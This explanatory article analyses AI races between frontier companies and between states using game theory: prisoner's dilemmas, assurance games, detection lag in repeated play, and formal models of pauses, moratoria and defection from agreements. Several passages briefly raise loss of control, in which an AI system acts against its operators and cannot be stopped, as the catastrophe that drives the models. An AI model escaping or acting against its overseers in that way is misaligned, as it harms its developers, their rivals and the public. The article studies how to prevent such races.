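# Cooperation between states and companies to prevent a damaging AI race

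## How competition over AI could leave every competitor worse off

An AI race is a competition in which developers of artificial intelligence value being first so much that they give up safety for speed. The competitors can be companies, chiefly the few frontier developers that train the most capable models, or states, above all the United States and China. Many researchers, officials and company heads believe that such a race pushes each competitor into risks it would refuse if it could count on the others to hold back. They want the competitors to agree to hold back, at least on the worst risks. Others answer that an agreement is unnecessary, that nobody could enforce one, or that it would mostly protect the companies already in front.

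People worried that competition could leave every competitor worse off long before AI. Economists study this problem in overfishing, and scholars of international politics study it in arms races. Both use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The argument, step by step

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out how this argument applies to companies. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and their paper offers reasoning but no original data. They start with the advantages of being first. The first company to release a new kind of system can patent it or keep its workings secret, make it costly for customers to leave, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals bid for them.

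Being careful slows a company down. Testing for longer, doing extra research and occasionally dropping a lucrative product all take money and time, and the more first place is worth, the more a company loses by being delayed. The company also does not bear all the harm that its haste may cause. If a faulty AI system knocks out a power grid, most of the people who lose power will never have bought anything from the company that made it. A court can make the company pay, but only as much as it has, so the company may give too little weight to the worst accidents when it makes its plans.

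If one company cuts its testing to save a month, it gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. Once all of them have done so, their order is roughly what it was before, but every system is more dangerous. Askell and colleagues think companies could keep cutting until even the winner barely gains from winning.

States gain military and economic power by developing AI quickly. The harms that spill over to others include loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that such a system would threaten both its developer and the developer's rivals.

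Several of these steps could fail. Being first is sometimes a disadvantage, because latecomers can copy the pioneer's research, see more of the market and know better what the law will allow. Askell and colleagues cite business scholars who argue that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's, and they present their own analysis as a pessimistic case that assumes at least a moderate reward for being first. Competition for speed also doesn't always undermine safety. Drug companies want to be first to market too, yet their industry shows no comparable decline in safety. The explanation the paper finds most plausible is that regulators, courts and buyers have made unsafe drugs expensive for the maker, which limits how far any company can cut safety. In 2019 AI developers faced hardly any such limit, because neither customers nor regulators could judge the safety of a neural network, and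 the developers themselves often had only a rough idea of it.

The competitors also have to dislike the outcome themselves. A price war hurts companies but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to avoid one. Axelrod (1984) notes in *The Evolution of Cooperation* that the public is likewise better off when the two arrested accomplices in the prisoner's dilemma betray each other. So if developers are content with the danger and only the public suffers, they have no reason to solve the problem by agreement, and someone else has to solve it. The size of the shared danger also matters. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both race do better than two who both hold back, unless the game includes a final risk of disaster.

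### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Some advocates call cooperation a precondition of safe AI, and the word can carry quite different claims.

Read strictly, the claim that cooperation is necessary means that the race will cause damage unless the competitors restrain one another. Any other way of preventing the damage would refute that claim. For example, one developer might be so far ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead. A government might impose minimum safety standards like those drug makers already face, or the danger might become so obvious that each competitor stops out of self-interest.

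Cooperation may not be enough to prevent the damage, even if all the competitors involved hold back. Companies that keep every promise to each other can still misjudge what they have built. Askell and colleagues note that a company may skimp on safety unintentionally because it fails to foresee the consequences. A rival outside the agreement could also cause the damage alone.

The modest claim is that cooperation lowers the risk, which can be true even if both of the stronger claims are false. It leaves open how much cooperation lowers the risk, and whether domestic regulation, deterrence or a protected lead could lower it as much with fewer drawbacks.

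Which claim fits depends a good deal on how the competitors rank the possible outcomes. Game theorists have names for the main rankings.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two competitors, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without knowing the other's choice. Axelrod uses the following payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff first in each cell.

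| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A either way, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 when each could have had 3. Promises do not help, because a player who believes the other's promise has 2 points to gain by breaking its own. Defecting means trying to gain on others by breaking or ignoring a restraint that they are keeping.

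Critics of a halt to advanced AI usually have something like this game in mind. They argue that if the United States stops and China continues, the United States loses, so it should continue whatever China does. Roussel and colleagues set out that argument in order to dispute it. They and several other writers propose instead a game in which a side that races alone also has something to fear. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 4 to each side, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0.

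| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An AI race between two competitors is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, when each prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. They have this preference because even the winner must live with whatever its own hurried system does. Each wants to hold back if it is sure the other will, but to race if it is sure the other will race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and what each competitor does depends on what it expects the other to do.

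Let p be the probability A assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint gives A 4 if B also restrains and 0 if B races, so A expects 4p. Racing gives A 3 if B restrains and 2 if B races, so A expects 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only when p is at least 2/3. Even at 60 per cent confidence, A expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If B is equally unsure, B races too, although both like mutual restraint best.

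No one can tell which table applies just by observing the world. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) places the contest between states over artificial general intelligence in the second group, provided their leaders come to understand the risks. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint makes sense to a self-interested player only if the payoffs change or the game is repeated. In an assurance game such as the stag hunt, a believable sign of the other side's intentions may be enough. If racing becomes so dangerous that a player prefers restraint even while its rival races, that player needs no agreement, and the claim that cooperation is necessary is false for it.

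### Five things that make restraint easier

Askell and colleagues do the same calculation with letters in place of numbers. They ask when the expected value of restraint exceeds that of racing, and they read off five factors that help:

- High trust: each developer thinks it likely that the others will hold back.
- Shared upside: mutual restraint is worth a lot to everyone, for instance because buyers pay more for safe systems.
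- Low exposure: a developer that holds back alone does not lose much, perhaps because the winner has agreed to share its profits.
- Low advantage: a developer that races while others hold back does not gain much, perhaps because a regulator fines it.
- Shared downside: everyone expects mutual racing to go badly.

In the assurance game, raising the value of mutual restraint from 4 to 5 lowers the confidence each competitor needs that the other will hold back from 2/3 to 1/2. Changing any of the other three payoffs by one point in favor of restraint has the same effect. Modest measures could therefore lead two competitors to hold back if they are already close to doing so.

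Adjustments that help in a stag hunt achieve much less in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and trust achieves nothing. With Axelrod's payoffs, A can expect 1 + p more points from racing than from restraint, where p is the probability it assigns to B's restraint, so A's temptation to race grows with its confidence in B. Only payoff changes large enough to turn the game into a different one would make restraint the better choice. Askell and colleagues point out that any adjustment that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, but not the reverse.

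They expect the factors to be weakest when the leading developers are close together, since saving a little time can then decide who comes first. They propose correcting mistaken beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation, sharing safety research, opening development to more outside scrutiny, and attaching rewards and penalties to safety standards. They prefer to open up gradually, with each side revealing a little more as the other does, because neither can then gain much by cheating at any single step. They concede that their table is crude, since real developers hold back to varying degrees, and where an agreement is vague the parties may not be able to tell whether someone has broken it.

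### Repeated play and the time it takes to notice a breach

A single round of the prisoner's dilemma is too bleak a model of rivals who expect to meet again. To study repeated play, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs and matched them against one another in games of 200 moves. The simplest of the fourteen entries, Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, won. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod published the result and held a second tournament with sixty-two entries, and tit for tat won again. The strategy is a form of conditional cooperation, which means holding back only as long as the others do.

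Tit for tat sustains cooperation only if players give enough weight to future payoffs. Axelrod measures this weight with a discount factor, w, the value of a payoff in the next round as a share of the same payoff now. The factor is below 1 because players prefer to have things sooner and because there may be no next round, for example if one of them goes bankrupt. At w = 0.9, a player who always cooperates against an opponent using tit for tat collects 30 points over the whole game, and one who always defects collects 14. At w = 0.3, the totals are 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting earns more points.

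These calculations assume that each player sees the other's move immediately. A developer that breaks a promise about AI may be able to hide it for a while, which changes the calculation. The time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties is called the detection lag. T is the temptation payoff for racing alone (5), R is the reward for mutual restraint (3), and P is the payoff for mutual racing (1). Suppose the detection lag is k rounds, and each side restrains itself until it discovers that the other has raced, then races permanently.

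A player who keeps the agreement gets R in every round, a total of R/(1 − w). One who breaks it gets T for k rounds and P in every round after that. The total is

T(1 − wᵏ)/(1 − w) + wᵏP/(1 − w).

Multiply both totals by (1 − w) and compare them. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

R ≥ T(1 − wᵏ) + wᵏP,

which rearranges to

wᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With 5, 3 and 1 the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The discount factor that restraint requires then rises with the lag:

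| Rounds before discovery (k) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

If competitors discount the future only because the rivalry might end, and cheating is discovered after one round, restraint survives even when each round has a 50 per cent chance of being the last. If discovery takes four rounds, restraint survives only when that chance is no higher than about 16 per cent. If a round lasts three months, a four-round delay means that a secret training programme stays hidden for a year.

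Permanent retaliation is the harshest response available, so it is the most favourable case for deterrence. Tit for tat forgives, which lets a cheat alternate between racing and restraint and collect alternating payoffs of 5 and 0. Deterring this requires a discount factor of at least 2/3, even when cheating is discovered after a single round. Forgiveness helps, though, when players sometimes misread each other's moves. Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance that a player would misread a move. Defections multiplied, but tit for tat still came first because it could return to cooperation where less forgiving programs could not.

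Axelrod concluded from results like these that arms control agreements are stable only if each side can discover violations before they accumulate. He also advised dividing a treaty into many small stages, so that cheating at any one stage gains little compared with what the later stages offer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find the same effect of delayed detection in a model of two AI companies, where a company gains more by breaking away the longer it can hide its progress.

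Axelrod differs from Askell and colleagues over trust. He argues that cooperation rests on a durable relationship, and that even players who dislike and distrust each other can cooperate, as opposing soldiers did when they tacitly spared one another in the trenches of the First World War. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a player in a one-off assurance game must rely on its beliefs about the other, and a long shared future is one of the better reasons to believe the other will cooperate.

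### When one lead settles the matter

Every number in the table depends on the victim being able to retaliate later. Suppose that k rounds of secret racing are enough to win for good, because the resulting system lets its owner shut everyone else out. The winner then receives V, the value per round of having won, instead of P, and breaking the agreement is worth T(1 − wᵏ) + wᵏV. If V is greater than R, this sum is greater than R at every value of w, so patience no longer protects restraint. If V is also greater than T, a more patient player is more tempted to break the agreement, because the larger payoff comes later.

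Expecting an AI race to have a finishing line undermines cooperation before anyone reaches it. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, neither player has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Both know this, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A competitor that expects to lose for good may also do something worse than race. Axelrod warns against trying to drive a rival power into bankruptcy, citing Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor because it preferred war to growing weaker under American sanctions.

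The prospects for cooperation therefore depend heavily on whether the AI race has an end. Askell and colleagues called the case for a definite end speculative and thought companies might go on competing to stay ahead indefinitely, with no final prize. Companies could then retaliate against a rival that stopped cooperating. But they added that very fast progress could make responsible development resemble a one-shot game, with no later round in which to retaliate, even if no single system were a sudden leap.

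Restraint is still possible when the prize is decisive. If the detection lag is shorter than the sprint needed to win, the others can still respond to a breach, and the condition for k rounds holds as before. Restraint can also survive if victory is dangerous. If a hurried winner has a good chance of losing control of its system, V may be lower than R, and a player who cares enough about the future then no longer gains by breaking away.

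### Companies and states as players

The same tables serve for companies and for states, but the two are in rather different positions.

Restraint becomes harder to justify as the number of competitors grows. Suppose that in the assurance game a single racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint. A competitor with one rival must be 67 per cent sure that the rival will hold back before it does the same. With five rivals who decide independently, it must be about 92 per cent sure of each. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, restates an older form of this argument, in which each player's restraint does less good as players are added, while the temptation to race stays the same. Several companies compete at the front of AI, and new ones can join them. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, reasoning that so few have the computing power and talent.

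Companies are subject to governments, whereas states have no authority above them that could enforce or forbid restraint. Axelrod regards getting people out of prisoner's dilemmas as one of government's main functions. People dislike paying taxes, but most pay because evasion can lead to prison. A fine on reckless AI development would work in the same way, by reducing what a company gains by racing while its rivals hold back. But rivals who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust rules, and Askell and colleagues say that joint work must comply with them.

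Companies and states also differ in how long they can expect to deal with their competitors. Conditional cooperation depends on the expectation of future dealings, which a company can cut short by moving abroad, failing, or selling itself to a competitor. A state can withdraw from an agreement, but great powers know that they will still be dealing with each other for decades. Axelrod considers this the feature of international relations most favorable to cooperation. State leaders are less permanent, however, and he notes that a politician with no prospect of re-election, like an executive about to change posts, has less reason to keep up cooperation that will mostly benefit a successor.

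If a company breaches an agreement, regulators, courts and customers can punish it, as can other companies. Punishment from outside the industry seems to matter a lot. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes in which an industry polices itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants on the industry's behalf, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care, possibly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs it with real penalties. Only other states can punish a state, and if they do so by racing in return, they add to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce.

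The contest between companies and the contest between states also affect each other. A government can regulate the companies in its territory, but companies can relocate, and Askell and colleagues warn that national rules may then lead regulators to compete with one another. A government that sees AI as a struggle with a foreign power has a further reason to go easy on its own developers, since slowing them down would also slow its own progress.

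## When two rival states gain by pausing: the formal models

So far the payoffs have been round numbers that illustrate a pattern. To work out when a state would prefer to pause, researchers build models in which the payoffs follow from things people can argue about, such as how far ahead the leader is, what winning is worth and how bad an accident would be. These models can show what a purely selfish government would have to believe for a pause to make sense, but they can't predict what governments will do.

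### Capability minus safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the risk of disaster. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

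A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The maximum capability µ determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by dropping precautions. Dropping all of them adds at most one point to the team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that point rarely changes the result, but if they range only up to 0.1, almost any team can win by being careless enough. Risk therefore falls as µ rises. It also falls as enmity falls, and usually rises with the number of teams.

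The surprising result concerns information. For enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

To see why knowledge increases the danger, suppose two teams know each other's capability and the runner-up is behind by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, and it then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. The two are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

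A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, may already be ahead. If it is, cutting precautions would only endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows only its own capability cuts precautions if that capability is low, but the winner can be careless only if every team's capability is low.

More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk falls from 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 per cent when both are public.

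### When luck also decides the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the competitor with the best score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add chance to a race between two states. Their decisiveness parameter measures how reliably a lead turns into victory. When it is zero, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As it grows without limit, the result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues' model.

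Higher decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous, because giving up a precaution raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness is harmful. States that can see each other's capabilities take more precautions if they find they are far apart, and fewer if they find they are close. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that value, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

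They illustrate the two effects with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about mass-producing long-range missiles but did not back up the claim. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the real gap might have prevented the build-up. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration between close rivals, and it set off the space race. The researchers chose these cases to fit the mechanism, so they show what it could look like but don't test it.

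The states in these models have made no agreement, so they cannot use what they learn about each other to check compliance. The information result therefore does not show that inspecting a rival's AI projects is a mistake. Learning how strong a rival is may tempt a state to sprint, but learning that the rival has kept its promise gives the state a reason to keep its own. An inspection scheme could try to verify compliance without revealing much about the rival's strength.

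### A catastrophe worse than defeat

In both models, a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. People who fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone would reject that assumption, and Roussel and colleagues drop it in a paper on when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Superintelligence here means AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive work, and a moratorium is an agreed halt to developing it. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Its threshold formulas follow from the payoffs it assumes, so the dispute is about the assumptions.

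Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once between pausing and racing. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and resources. It is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
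- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is what both states lose in a catastrophe. A catastrophe is therefore worth −C to each, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck decides the race. It is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, which carries no risk. If it races, its safety level falls to 0.85, and it causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time when it wins. As in the older models, a state gains as much speed as it gives up in safety, so racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as 0.15 more capability. Dividing this by the uncertainty, σ, gives the boost from racing, B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, then B is 1.5, and one of two equal states can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent by racing while the other pauses.

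Each state has two thresholds for C. Let L be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1.

If the rival races, the state does best to pause anyway when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1.

For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, L is 0.5. The first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. Since defeat is worth 0 here, a C of 1.59 means that a catastrophe is 1.59 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A state that considers a catastrophe at least this bad will join a pause, but it will pause alone only if it considers a catastrophe more than five times as bad as that.

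At C = 3, between the two thresholds, the expected payoffs are as follows.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| A races | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

This is an assurance game. A should pause if it thinks there is at least a 48 per cent chance that B will. At C = 2 the game has the same form, but A needs to be 79 per cent sure. Greater fear of catastrophe can therefore reduce how confident A needs to be that B will pause.

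### Four outcomes

Comparing C with the thresholds of both states gives four possible outcomes.

In Preemption, the only stable result is that both states race. For two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, this happens when C is below 1.59, and they are then in a prisoner's dilemma.

In Trust, when C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the states are in an assurance game, and diplomacy can make the difference.

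In Safe Harmony, both states pause. Equal states reach it when C is above 8.86, and each would then pause even if its rival raced.

Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2, it has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. It would lose a lot from an accident and gain little from extra speed, so it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds 1.35. The laggard will not join a pause until C reaches 3.56, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. So when C is between 1.35 and 3.56, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

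In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier model of races between states for risky technology, the laggard is more patient. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

A large lead also makes trust less important. With a gap of 0.2, both states pause once C exceeds 3.56, because the laggard knows that the frontrunner will pause anyway. With σ at 0.1, the formulas rule out the Trust outcome once the gap exceeds about 0.13, whatever the winner's advantage.

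Whether states must cooperate to avoid the race thus depends on which outcome they face. Subversion is the difficult case because assurances cannot help. The frontrunner's restraint does not lead the laggard to stop, so the laggard needs a reason of its own.

### A smaller prize and a less certain winner

Roussel and colleagues map these outcomes for a winner's advantage of 1 and of 0.7 at the same uncertainty, and again for a winner's advantage of 1 at twice the uncertainty. For two equal states the thresholds are:

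| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Joins a rival's pause when C is at least | Pauses alone when C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

Lowering W to 0.7 roughly halves the fear of catastrophe that states need before they will join a pause. The winner's advantage is smaller when the loser also benefits from the winner's AI, when the states are less hostile, or when a technical lead takes a long time to become a military one. Governments can influence some of these conditions. For example, a credible promise to share the benefits of superintelligence would lower W directly.

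Doubling the uncertainty (σ) has an even larger effect on a state's willingness to pause alone, because extra speed adds less to its chance of winning when luck matters more. In the model, σ measures uncertainty about who builds superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built at all, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always builds it.

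That uncertainty probably shrinks as a technology matures. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, and by 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project had reached 0.4 per cent of the country's GDP. If AI follows the same path, states will find it easier to agree on a pause early, when fewer of them are convinced they need one.

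### How much rests on the assumptions

The 15 per cent risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys covered the risk from advanced AI in general, not the added danger of a race between states. Roussel and colleagues also note that median forecasts of extinction are nearer 5 per cent.

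Putting 5 per cent into the formulas, with equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, raises the threshold for joining a pause from 1.59 to 2.93 and lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.86 to 5.16. At 30 per cent, the two thresholds are 0.58 and 21.3. A more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier and a lone pause much harder. This odd pattern arises because a single number stands for both the risk and the speed, so a state that takes twice the risk also gets twice the head start. If cutting corners were very dangerous but not much faster, both thresholds would fall, and the case for pausing would be stronger than the paper suggests.

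"Pause" also has an unusual meaning in this model. When both states pause, one still wins, safely, and the other still loses, which sounds more like very careful development than a moratorium. Two equal states with W = 1 get 0.5 each because each has an even chance of supremacy. A real halt would preserve the current balance of power, which a cautious government might value well above an even chance of world leadership, though an ambitious one might value it less.

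Roussel and colleagues model only a choice between pausing and racing, though governments also have options in between. They defend the binary choice as closer to how policy works, but expect that a third option, continuing with more safety, would be rational in a narrow range of conditions. They concede that more players would probably shrink the range in which a moratorium is stable. Their race also ends with the first superintelligence, so the loser can no longer cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race becomes more dangerous when the losing state's tests can also cause disasters, because neither side gets the full benefit of its own caution.

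Treating each country as a single player also hides the incentives of the leaders and companies within it. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick gain to greater safety over the next decade. The companies developing AI have their own reasons to hurry.

The most important number, C, is the harm that states expect from a catastrophe, so a government that underrates the danger will race even if the true harm would justify a pause. The model gives both governments the same C, but they may disagree. Suppose that one of two equal states puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first always pauses and the second always races. This is the same result as in Subversion, although neither state is behind.

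Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived risk is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered over 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This is decent evidence that more people worry about AI. But the case for a moratorium depends on whether the leaders of the United States or China think losing control would be twice as bad as losing the race, or ten times as bad, and we can learn little about that from this evidence. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates and that the room for a moratorium seems limited for now.

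### Leaving an agreement already in force

An agreement that both states wanted to sign can still fail if one later sees a chance to get ahead in secret. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model that temptation in *Part III* of a report series on AI chips that can prove how their owners use them. In their model, two powers have an agreement that keeps the balance between them, and each values the agreement at 1. If one defects, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race follows.

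Three numbers decide whether defecting pays: the value of winning the race, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie set both losing and catastrophe at 0. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × (1 − probability of catastrophe) × defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1, the agreement holds only while the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56. The limit for other values is:

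| Value of winning | Catastrophe probability 0.1 | Catastrophe probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

The defector's chance of winning depends on how long the breach goes undetected. If the rival notices almost at once, the two start the race nearly level and the chance is close to 0.5. A long secret head start raises it. Good monitoring can therefore preserve an agreement when the limit is 0.56, though only by a small margin, but not when the limit is below 0.5, because then even a breach that the rival discovers immediately is worth trying.

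Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable value for winning and 0.1 a reasonable minimum for the probability of catastrophe, which gives them the comfortable limit of 0.74. The 1.5 is a compromise between a state that is content with what it has, which would put the value near 1, and a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, which would put it between 2 and 10. At 10, even a 50 per cent chance of winning would be tempting unless the probability of catastrophe was above 80 per cent.

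If the danger is great enough, no head start makes defection worthwhile. The paper says this happens when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning, but its own inequality implies a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is one third rather than two thirds, so the agreement is safer in this respect than the paper claims.

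The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe matters more. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting. For example, if winning is worth 2 and the probability of catastrophe is 0.1, raising the value of a safe defeat from 0 to 0.25 lowers the limit from 0.56 to 0.49, and fast detection is no longer enough.

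Roussel and colleagues separate the two outcomes in the other direction, by leaving defeat at 0 and making catastrophe worse. With catastrophe at −3, the limit rises to 0.72. How sturdy an agreement looks thus depends on whether its members see defeat as bearable or see catastrophe as much worse than anything a rival could do to them.

The same calculation applies to joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still sign. With their example values, however, it would not, because racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, and the agreement is worth only 1. It would sign if it put the probability of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if the laggard offered concessions, which could be small, that raised the agreement's value above 1.08.

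### A race that takes years

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines what happens when countries can revise their choices during the race. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

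The models start with two countries that each make a single choice between normal and accelerated development. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) in expected rewards but loses c.

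For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain from accelerating alone is 2. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 1 and an assurance game if c is 3. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, similarly concludes that accounting for cumulative dangers such as misuse and misaligned AI could create conditions for cooperation.

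Abraham and colleagues' model has no equivalent of Safe Harmony. However large c is, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better to accelerate too, because the rival's haste already imposes the full cost on both. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careful state lowers the risk whenever it wins. Restraint by one side does some good if the main danger is a faulty system in the winner's hands. But if any hurried project can cause the catastrophe, a state that holds back alone still faces the danger and gives up the prize, so an agreement is necessary.

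In a repeated version of the game, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, collecting smaller returns from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Suppose each country holds back until the other accelerates and then accelerates for good. If the interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint is stable when the shared cost c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a gain of 2 and a 10 per cent chance, c only has to exceed 0.2, compared with 2 in the single-choice game. The threshold is lower because a defector gets only one round's head start before its rival responds, and AGI probably won't arrive in that round.

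The returns each country earns before AGI arrives could upset this result. When AGI is distant, these returns matter most, and restraint is stable if both countries earn more from careful development than from faster development. That might be true if accidents put customers off. But if faster development makes both countries richer, restraint is harder to sustain when AGI is distant. Abraham and colleagues leave open which case applies. They also hold the chance of AGI constant from round to round, although they acknowledge that it might rise as knowledge accumulates. If it rises, each round becomes more like a one-time choice, and an agreement that was stable early on may become unstable shortly before it matters most.

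Each country can retaliate only if it knows what the other has done. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing firms, considers a case where the risk is high enough that each firm would stop if and only if its rivals did. If the firms can't observe one another properly, they enter a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first.

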